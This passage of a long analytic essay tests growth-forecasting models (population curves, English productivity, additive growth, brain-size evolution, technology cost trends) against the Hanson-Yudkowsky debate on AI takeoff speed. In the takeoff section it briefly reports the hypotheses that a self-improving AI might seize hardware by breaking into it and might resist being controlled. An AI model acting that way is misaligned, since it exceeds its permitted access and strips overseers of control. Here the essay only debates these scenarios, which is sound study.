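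Roodman also argued that nobody can say one curve fits better than another without a model of the errors. Anyone can write population as any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, plus an error term that absorbs whatever the curve misses. A claim about fit becomes testable only with an assumption about the errors, such as independence. Kremer had at least checked his errors, and Roodman thought that Garfinkel's invented world with no growth before 1700 did not deal with this.

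Roodman is right about the method, but the method does not favour the single curve. Kremer's errors were strongly correlated over the full record, and Roodman's preferred model failed its own test for serial correlation. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes have ended.

Christiano objected that three exponentials joined together have more constants than a hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. A fair comparison has to penalize each extra constant. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations from the log-likelihood for each constant, which is about 2 units with Hanson's 54 observations. His sum of exponentials has eight constants and a simple hyperbola has three, so the sum's log-likelihood has to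 be more than 10 units higher for the rule to favor it. Using the errors Hanson reported, it is about 46 units higher if the errors are independent.

They are not independent, so the real margin is much smaller. A hyperbola without lasting shocks is also a weak model to compare against. Christiano expected Roodman's version to do better than a series of exponentials once both allow for noise. That is a reasonable guess, but it did not come from a published comparison.

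He added that the exponentials fit the data since 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that a phase transition need not look like a sum of exponentials. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, for example, probably caused much of the early modern rise in population and could easily have distorted the curve. But if the transition can have any shape, the data can hardly count against it, and it predicts very little. Christiano said such additions push him towards the view that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

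### Britain, China and the causes of the transition

Garfinkel prefers a phase transition mostly because of economic history, not fitted curves. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain. China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians usually think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. This would be odd if population were the main source of new ideas. Garfinkel also notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, so bad institutions can hold growth far below what a country's size would allow. Perhaps every country before 1700 faced such barriers.

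He listed seven ways in which economies before industry differed from modern ones, including their energy sources, their transport and their lack of organised research. Christiano thought the list weakened the case, because seven causes that changed independently would produce gradual acceleration, and a jump requires a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's account as such a reason. In that account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines led to further growth. This is plausible, though Garfinkel admits such accounts never fully satisfy him.

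*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) falls between the two. The economist Charles Jones built a model that keeps Kremer's feedback between people and ideas but lets parents choose how many children to have. The model also takes two inputs from outside: the share of output that goes to inventors, which depends on property rights, and temporary shocks such as war and famine. In the model, the number of new ideas per year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, earlier knowledge for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245.

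In this model, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of constants, though its date can vary. Without the twentieth-century improvement in property rights, it would have come more than 300 years later. The factor of 245 needs some caution, because Jones introduced the outside changes to make the model match the population record exactly. The factor therefore partly measures whatever the feedback between people and ideas does not account for, and it relies on the same doubtful early figures.

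The disagreement about the past affects the forecast less than one might expect. Garfinkel thinks that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump in growth above 50%, since growth has already jumped twice. Roodman adds that Hanson's modes also end in something like an infinity if each leads to a faster one. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

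Christiano's example of how a jump might look from inside is more useful for judging whether takeoff would be smooth or sudden. In his example, an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds 5% a year to total growth, and a year or two later it adds 10%. The new sector grows fast from the start, but growth in the whole economy passes through intermediate rates. The economic historian Anton Howes made the related point that a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

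### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

England has unusually good records of wages and population, so it offers a better test than world totals. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) used the English records to estimate productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

When the population falls and the land stays the same, each worker has more land to work with, and wages rise. The simplest version of their model is:

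log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour

If α is known, any change in wages that the number of workers does not explain is a change in productivity. The Black Death of 1348 can be used to estimate α because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down. They estimated α at 0.70, so a 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%.

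From 1300 to 1450, plagues halved England's population and real wages rose sharply. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, which would be impossible if productivity had grown in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the old relationship between wages and population would predict.

To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that average productivity growth was constant except for two breaks. They fixed one at 1810, for the Industrial Revolution, and used the data to estimate when the other occurred between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600. In the simplest version of the model, there was a 60% probability that this break came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. The table shows average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the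 model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version, which allows for the switch to coal. Before steam power, most of England's energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. Energy use in England and Wales rose about elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, while energy from sources other than coal rose by only 72%. Land therefore became less of a limit, and extra workers no longer pulled wages down as much. Once the model includes this, it needs much less productivity growth to explain why wages rose while the population grew so quickly.

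The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented jump in growth in history, but its estimated size depends on how one classifies coal. With the same wages and population, productivity grows either 19% a decade, doubling in 36 years, or 5% a decade, doubling in about 140. A forecaster using the Industrial Revolution to estimate the size of the next speed-up should know which rate is relevant, and probably neither is relevant to total output.

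Zero growth for 350 years is weaker evidence for a phase transition than it seems, because the English data cannot rule out slow growth. The 95% interval for that period runs from −1% to 1% a decade, and Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. The method also assumes that growth changes in steps, so it would show even a gradual acceleration as steps.

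The years from 1600 to 1800 are harder to reconcile with a sudden change. Growth stayed at an intermediate rate for six or seven generations, long enough for anyone with good statistics to notice. The change was much quicker when measured in doublings, because productivity grew only 2% a decade and so rose by only about half over the whole period. If doubling times are much shorter in the next transition, an intermediate stage of half a doubling might last only a few years.

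These estimates also create a problem for Kremer's explanation, in which population grows until income falls back to subsistence, because in England this adjustment was very slow. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population needed 116 years to recover half its losses if the model allows for changes in the number of days people worked, and 354 years if it does not. Adjustment at this speed is fast enough for the explanation to work over ten thousand years, but too slow for it to account for the acceleration between 1600 and 1800.

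### Growth by constant amounts

Modern productivity data are far better than anything from before 1800, and they raise a different problem for Hanson's exponential growth modes. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity in modern economies does not grow exponentially. (The first of them is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They compare two models:

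exponential: next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)

additive: next year's productivity = this year's + b

Both models include random noise and allow the trend to drift slowly. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first. By 1987 the level had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25%, and by 2007 it was 1%. The additive model therefore predicts the slowdown in percentage growth that has long puzzled economists.

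Jones and colleagues tested the models on US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years 1942 to 1946. For each year, they used the data up to then to estimate the trend and forecast productivity ten years later. They scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the actual result. The scores were inconclusive until 1960, but by the end of the record the probability of the additive model was close to 1, even when they started by strongly favouring the exponential one. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries tested, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger, and even Taiwan's growth miracle looked additive.

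If a quantity grows by a constant amount b each year, its growth rate is b divided by its level, so B is −1 in the growth equation. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before. US productivity took 40 years to double after 1947, and if it kept growing by the same amount each year, the next doubling would take 80 years, until 2067.

This undermines the idea of a "next exponential". Hanson could compare modes because each had a single doubling time, but linear growth doesn't have one. At the 1947 growth rate US productivity would double in 28 years, and at the 2007 rate in 69, so the size of the speed-up from farming to industry depends on when one measures it. If the next mode is also linear, only steeper, its doubling time will lengthen as it proceeds. Even a correct forecast of the initial doubling time would be little help in predicting growth a few doublings later.

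Output per hour, however, curves upwards even when productivity rises in a straight line, because companies buy more machines as productivity rises. If a third of income goes to capital, output per hour eventually grows with the 1.5th power of time. Its growth rate still falls, but each doubling takes 1.6 times as long as the last, instead of twice as long. Population growth and poorer countries catching up can also keep world output growing at a steady percentage for decades. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they can reject the exponential model's strong upward curve but not every weaker one.

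The additive model does not rule out another acceleration either. In the US data, with productivity in 1890 set to 1, the yearly increase was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model predicted this change. A forecast of the next acceleration from the US data would rest on this single example.

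## Brain evolution and the argument for a sudden takeoff

The forecasts so far all extend a curve from the past. In a debate with Hanson in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody should extend such a curve to an AI that can redesign itself. The debate was a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls that Hanson expected AI to develop the way farming and industry did, with many people's inventions building on each other. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might get far ahead of everyone else before they could react. Hanson's next growth mode would also be fast, with the economy doubling every week or two, but the whole economy would speed up together.

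### An improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky started from two optimisation curves, which track what an improving process produces over time. The first is the evolution of the hominid brain. He argued that natural selection applied roughly constant pressure and that brains improved at a steady or rising pace. The second is human knowledge, which grew exponentially or faster while the design of the brains working on it stayed more or less fixed.

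In both cases the product did little to improve the process that made it. Smarter hominids did not make natural selection any less blind. Science has improved its own methods, but nobody has yet used it to rebuild the brain's basic way of learning. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be rebuilding its basic way of learning.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bondholder who sets the interest aside gets the same amount every year, so the total rises in a straight line, y = m × t, while one who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth, dy/dt = m × y. He reasoned that if reinvestment alone turns a straight line into an exponential, a process that already grows exponentially should also change shape when its products start doing the research. He thought it would be very odd if computers kept improving at the same exponential rate once they were designing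 their successors.

Yudkowsky expected one of two outcomes. Either each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress stops, or each makes the next one come faster and progress explodes. For an AI to improve at a pace that people could follow, the returns to its efforts would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered very unlikely. He declined to quantify any of this because he expected bottlenecks and lucky breaks that nobody could predict with a model.

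Some of those lucky breaks would speed up progress even without much feedback. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at 2 billion cycles a second. By Yudkowsky's count, hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting it or breaking into it. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make a mediocre AI improve ten times as fast, which would shorten a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. The argument about feedback doesn't depend on a sudden gain in hardware, and a sudden takeoff is possible even if that argument is wrong.

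### How steadily hominid brains grew

Brains do not fossilise, but the inside of a skull gives a good estimate of their volume. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) fitted six models to brain sizes estimated from skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. Three models were simple: steady growth, a random walk with no trend, and variation around a fixed average. The other three began with variation around a fixed average and then switched once, to a different average, a random walk or steady growth. The paper compared the models using a version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants.

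Steady growth fit best by far of the six models and accounted for 68% of the variation. It remained the best fit whatever the size and position of the time bins. But Du and colleagues had grouped the skulls into bins of 200,000 years, so they fitted the models to only about 14 averages. They also worked with logarithms, so "steady" here means growth by a constant percentage, or exponential growth.

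*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines data from 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls from 98 dates. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of brain size rises by 0.416 per million years, a doubling time of about 1.7 million years. This is about a twentieth of the 34-million-year doubling time that Hanson used for the largest animal brains.

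A straight line hides a good deal, though. Gingerich divided the series into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the error in dating a skull, and found two periods of growth separated by a long pause. With narrower or wider bins, the same skulls gave different answers:

| Width of bins | 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago | 2.0 to 1.5 million | 1.5 to 0.7 million | 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
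| 50,000 years | no change | random change | no change | random change |
| 100,000 years | no change | growth | no change | growth |
| 200,000 years | random change | growth | random change | growth |

With no bins, the series looks mostly static, and a single line fitted to the whole series shows growth throughout. This helps reconcile Gingerich's findings with those of Du and colleagues. They used the widest of these bins, and none of their six models allowed growth to stop and start twice, so they never tested the pattern Gingerich found.

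In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 285 skulls, allowing for body weight and for which species descended from which. To deal with uncertain dates, family trees and species labels, they ran every model on 1,000 versions of the data. They found that brains grew within species over time, faster in later species, and that new species did not start with a jump in relative brain size. They conclude that the record contradicts both the theory of short bursts between long pauses and the theory of one constant pressure on all hominins.

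The acceleration is less certain than the growth within species. The model that tests for acceleration fit worse than one that simply gives each species its own trend (−888 against −939, where lower is better). Also, 184 of the 285 skulls had no body weight of their own, so Püschel and colleagues drew weights at random from the range for similar specimens.

Yudkowsky's description of the output, a steady or accelerating increase, therefore fits brain volume reasonably well over millions of years, but his description of the input does not hold up. Du and colleagues calculated that uninterrupted selection of ordinary strength would enlarge brains by about 20% every 300,000 years. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period except one, from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. They infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes too short to detect in the fossil record, separated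 by long stretches of drift or no change.

Selection may not have acted directly on brain size. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand because they are genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development, not because of direct selection for large brains. This is only one model, but it fits the fossils using a cause almost opposite to the one Yudkowsky assumed.

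The argument assumes that selection pressure on hominids was constant. If it was, and brains grew at a steady or rising pace, improving a brain did not get much harder as brains got better. But if the pressure rose or was intermittent, the fossils are also compatible with steeply rising difficulty. Nobody has measured the pressure on hominids over three million years, so we cannot tell from the fossils how much harder improvement became.

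### Brain volume and ability

Volume is also a poor measure of ability, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to explain. He himself pointed out that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together don't match the ability of one human. He thought that changes in how the brain works mattered much more than its size, and that brains may have grown larger just because these improvements made extra size worthwhile.

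Anthropologists use volume partly because it is easy to measure and skulls are available from nearly every period. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) says only that large brains are "somehow associated" with the way we think. It also criticises treating human evolution as the gradual change of a single lineage, a habit the biologist Ernst Mayr encouraged in 1950. Two late species with small brains, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, fit such a trend badly. Gingerich left both out of the calculations because they are clearly distinct from the lineage that led to modern humans. Omitting them is reasonable for a history of our own ancestors, but it makes growth in brain size look more inevitable than it was.

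Correcting for body size helps less than one might hope. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that the human brain is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our weight. The expected size depends on how brain size relates to body size, and biologists long assumed that this relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) examined 4,679 species, from bees to whales, and found that the line bends almost everywhere.

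The last 10,000 years are the clearest example of what a forecast based only on skulls would miss. People invented farming, writing and science in that time. Yet brains have become slightly smaller since the end of the last ice age, according to Gingerich.

### Growing knowledge with unchanging brains

We have no direct record of how much people knew in 5000 BC. The best substitutes are the population and output series from the earlier sections, which accelerate over the long run, though perhaps in a few separate episodes. Yudkowsky mostly relied on Hanson's growth modes here.

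Human brains may have stayed the same, but world population has grown from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to more than 8 billion, a 2,000-fold increase, and a growing share of those people do research. Part of the growth in knowledge therefore comes from having more brains. Since the Second World War, productivity in rich countries seems to have grown closer to linearly than exponentially, even though the number of researchers kept rising. So a fixed set of brains building on its own knowledge would probably progress much more slowly than exponentially.

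Several readers of the debate also objected that the loop had closed long ago, since people augment their brains with writing and machines, and engineers need current computers to design the next generation. One reader noted that each generation of chips took more help from machines than the one before, yet the doubling time did not shorten, and concluded that rising difficulty had roughly offset the gains from better tools.

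Yudkowsky replied that none of this changes how the brain learns, which he sees as the source of most of the power. That difference is real, but partial feedback in chips still produced steady exponential growth for decades, the outcome he considered very unlikely for complete feedback.

### How narrow the middle is

The growth equation from the first section, growth rate = s × y^B, lets us check the claim that a self-improving process will fizzle or explode. Let y be the AI's ability, measured by how fast it does research, and let the first doubling take one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it.

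| B | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,023 years | 1,024 years | never |
| −0.2 | 20 years | 4 years | never |
| −0.05 | 12 years | 17 months | never |
| 0 | 10 years | 1 year | never |
| 0.05 | 8.6 years | 8.5 months | 29 years |
| 0.2 | 5.8 years | 3 months | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours | 2 years |

Yudkowsky is right that, given unlimited time, only a B of exactly zero keeps the doubling time constant, and any other value leads to very slow growth or to infinity. But people would live through the first ten doublings, not the limit. At B = −0.2, which counts as a fizzle, the AI becomes a thousand times as capable in 20 years, and its doubling time has only quadrupled. At B = 0.2, an explosion, the same increase takes almost six years. Either would transform the world, but slowly enough for people to notice.

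Whether the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is narrow depends on which values of B are plausible. Estimates for past human growth run from −1, for modern productivity, to a little over 1 in some of Kremer's regressions. If every value from −1 to 1 were equally likely, B would fall between −0.2 and 0.2 one time in five. There is no good reason to think they are equally likely, especially for AI, but one in five is too large to dismiss. The equation also describes much smoother growth than Yudkowsky had in mind, since he expected jumps and bottlenecks, which could carry an AI quickly through that range or hold it there.

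The starting pace matters as much as the exponent. If the first doubling takes a week, every time in the table shrinks by a factor of 52, and the "fizzle" at B = −0.2 brings a thousandfold increase in under five months. If the first doubling takes ten years, the explosion at B = 0.2 is still 77 years away. One reader made the same point about Yudkowsky's own equation, dy/dt = m × y, arguing that the constant m should be estimated because it can have any value and no value is special. Another wanted to see equations with specific numbers before accepting that an explosion was close to inevitable. Without them, this reader argued, Yudkowsky could not claim that a takeoff would last an hour or a day rather than six months.

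Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis. A person can estimate the size of the small region of space it must pass through to hit Earth without being able to predict exactly where it will go. He said that growth on a human timescale seems normal to us because it is all we have experienced, just as liveable temperatures seem normal although most of the universe is far hotter or far colder.

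As the second reader replied, people will do the work of improving the AI for years, and even afterwards it will depend on a human economy for its parts. Its progress therefore starts at a human pace, inside the supposedly narrow region, whereas this answer treats its rate of improvement as a random draw from everything physically possible. How long progress stays in that region depends on B and on the starting rate, both of which Yudkowsky had declined to estimate.

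### Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that can each help improve the others, and it plans to improve them in private until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. He pointed out that bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have had a lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

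The closest real case was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood much of what was coming decades before nearly everyone else, and they used their own tools. Yet according to Hanson, in his book with Yudkowsky, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

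Yudkowsky put the difference down mainly to how fast a project's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's mouse made programmers somewhat more productive and left their brains as they were. I think that explanation is probably correct for Engelbart,

 but it also shows how hard the theory is to test. Any past case of tools improving tools that led to moderate growth can count as insufficient feedback, and then no past case can count against the theory.

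Hanson's main complaint concerned Yudkowsky's abstractions. He wrote that any new thing is either completely unprecedented or one more example of something familiar, depending on the abstraction one picks. New ways to grow have opened up further ways to grow before, so he wanted to know how closely an AI that changes its own design resembles those cases. He demanded that Yudkowsky's abstractions first succeed on familiar cases with plenty of data, as ideas from the economics of growth already had.

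Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to describe the feedback loop can't be used to rule out the loop's effects. A law relating the pressure and temperature of a gas can pass every test and still fail once the gas has collapsed into a black hole. The 1960 population forecast supports this part of the argument, since its curve failed once people chose to have fewer children, but in that case growth slowed. A change in the causes of growth is a reason to distrust the old curve, but predicting whether growth will be faster or slower than the curve requires some knowledge of the new causes.

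### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a way to make the dispute more exact. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, and asks what return an AI gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking. Yudkowsky suggests that each side write down the laws of return it considers possible, work out what each law implies about the past, and discard those that don't match what happened.

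He illustrates the range of possible returns with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Applied loosely to AI, this gives three positions:

- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so w units of work return only log(w). If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives a return of 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and another round adds almost nothing.
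- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and no single AI contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, with doubling times of a month to a year, though Hanson had not confirmed the description.
- With k far above 1, an AI reinvests its gains within a short time by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, and leaves everyone else behind. This is Yudkowsky's own position.

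The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. Without the delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as an argument by analogy, but it illustrates his claim about the narrow middle. The range of k in which a reactor grows at a manageable pace is less than 1% wide, and Fermi reached it on the first attempt because he understood the physics and pulled the control rod out in small steps. A narrow range is much easier to hit deliberately than by chance. Yudkowsky replies that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons, and that an AI, unlike uranium, might resist being controlled.

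Yudkowsky's main historical evidence against a fizzle is the hominid brain. He argues that the returns to natural selection cannot have been logarithmic, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but the fossil record is broadly consistent with it. Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years. If the gains in the two periods were at all comparable, each step cannot have taken ten times as long as the last.

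The skull record can't rule out milder laws. At a doubling time of 1.7 million years, brain volume has doubled slightly less than twice in the whole record. If brains followed a curve with B = −0.2, the second doubling would have taken 15% longer than the first, and with B = 0.2, 13% less time. Either difference is about 250,000 years or less, while the pause between Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted 800,000 years. No analysis of these skulls could tell the two curves apart, although for an AI the first would mean a gradual slowdown and the second an explosion within eight years.

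Other evidence has the same difficulty. In the 2008 debate, a participant noted that chess players improve roughly in proportion to the time they study, while chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for the same gains. Yudkowsky explained that the programs searched through moves, whereas people learn the regularities of the game. If so, the way returns scale with effort depends on how good the algorithm is, and a pattern measured on one system may not hold for its successor. Productivity that rises by constant amounts looks like evidence for a fizzle, but Yudkowsky can reply that the researchers behind it could not upgrade their brains.

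The programme therefore rules out the most pessimistic laws for natural selection, up to the human level. It does not determine the returns beyond that level, or whether what was difficult for evolution is also difficult for engineers. Yudkowsky also does not expect it to reveal when an intelligence explosion would occur. The programme is useful in practice because it requires both sides to name an observation that would count against them, which they rarely did in the blog posts of 2008.

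### What evolution was selecting for

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, yet only humans build cities. Yudkowsky thought this "lightly" suggested a threshold, a point at which a few final changes turn a mediocre mind into an extremely capable one. He also cited a sudden improvement in tools tens of thousands of years ago, though older finds Hanson collected make that change look much less sudden.

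Our ancestors' rapid progress may also be due to unusual luck, through the same selection effect that Roodman mentioned for humanity's economic takeoff. One participant in the debate replied that such luck should be spread over the whole history of life, not concentrated in the last few million years. That seems right as a starting assumption, but it leaves open how much luck there was.

Paul Christiano, who defended continuous growth against Garfinkel, replies more directly that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technological ability. A talent for engineering or for passing on complicated knowledge was of little use to an ape in a forest, so chimpanzees are far worse at technology than a brain of their size could be. When conditions changed and these abilities became useful, a modest amount of further evolution made an enormous difference. AI developers, by contrast,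 work on useful abilities at every stage, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar in 2008. If the human leap came from a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, he did not expect AI to show the same jump, and he expected AI to be useful at an earlier stage than the history of our species suggests. Christiano's reply works best for abilities that developers can measure and sell, and is weaker for any they neglect to test. It also concerns only how AI reaches the human level, and a gradual approach to that level is compatible with every value of B in the table.

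## How far ahead technology trends can be forecast

World population, world output and the hominid skulls each give only one data series, so a curve fitted to one of them can only be tested on later data from the same series. Technology prices come in dozens of separate series, from transistors to beer, so researchers can test thousands of forecasts and measure how fast the errors grow as they forecast further ahead.

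### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units ever made.

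Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They ran hindcasts, like Hanson's from 1900, from every possible starting date. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as good. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. A formula that combined Moore's law with Wright's fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

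Wright's law had some advantage in this test. It predicts cost from cumulative production, and the test used actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that

cost = C × e^(−at) and cumulative production = P × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first makes cost proportional to production^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year while production doubled roughly every three years, which is equivalent to a 26% fall in cost with each doubling of production. Nagy and colleagues found that nearly all the technologies they studied followed this pattern. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later found in *How well do experience curves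 predict technological progress?* that when one law forecasts too high or too low, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production began to grow faster. If solar production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law predicts that costs would eventually fall about 20% a year, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling 10% a year. This matters for forecasting a takeoff because faster production growth makes technology improve faster only under Wright's law. The 62 series contain too few such changes in production growth to settle which law is right.

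### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a trend line, and when the latest price lay far from the line, their forecast for the next year jumped back to it. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price instead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

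y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling. The random shock n_t has standard deviation K, called the volatility. The effects of shocks persist, as they do in Roodman's model of world output.

A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift by their average. The changes in between cancel out, so this is just the total change divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, and its error has two parts:

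error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. But a mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m. Past shocks caused that mistake, and they are independent of future ones, so the two variances can also be added:

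variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend. A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first.

As with Hanson's speed-ups, the intervals need Student's t distribution, here with m − 1 degrees of freedom, because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes.

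### From ten or forty observations to a halving time

Farmer and Lafond estimated that the log cost of solar panels has a yearly drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The central forecast for 20 years ahead would be the same whether these estimates came from 10 or 40 past yearly changes. The log cost falls by 2.0, which takes the cost to 14% of today's, with a halving time of 0.693/0.10 = 6.9 years.

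With 10 past changes, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 40 = 60, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √60 = 1.16. With 40 past changes, the sum is 20 + 10 = 30, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √30 = 0.82. Multiplying these by the t values for 95%, 2.26 and 2.02, gives a fall in log cost of 2.0 ± 2.63 and 2.0 ± 1.66. So the 95% range for the cost in 20 years is 1% to 187% of today's cost with 10 changes, and 3% to 71% with 40.

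These intervals assume independent shocks, but Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. They allowed for this by letting each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's fresh noise. The variance then becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [ (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ ]

which is the simpler formula again if θ is zero. Their preferred value for θ is 0.63. It nearly doubles the variance in this example and widens the intervals by about 35%.

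The table turns both versions into 95% bounds on the halving time. The bounds for the underlying trend cover only the uncertainty in the drift. The bounds for the average over the next 20 years also include the shocks still to come. (The formula with serial correlation is only approximate for records as short as 10 years.)

| Past changes | Shocks | Cost in 20 years, as a share of today's | Halving time of the underlying trend | Average halving time over the next 20 years |
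|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | independent | 1% to 187% | 3.3 years to no limit | 3.0 years to no limit |
| 40 | independent | 3% to 71% | 4.7 to 13 years | 3.8 to 41 years |
| 10 | correlated | 0.4% to 459% | 2.8 years to no limit | 2.5 years to no limit |
| 40 | correlated | 1.4% to 130% | 4.2 to 20 years | 3.3 years to no limit |

"No limit" means that the cost might not fall at all. A decade of data is therefore not enough to establish that this technology is improving, even though its cost fell by almost two thirds over that time. The lower bounds change much less than the upper ones, so such data rule out very fast progress more effectively than very slow progress, provided the trend continues.

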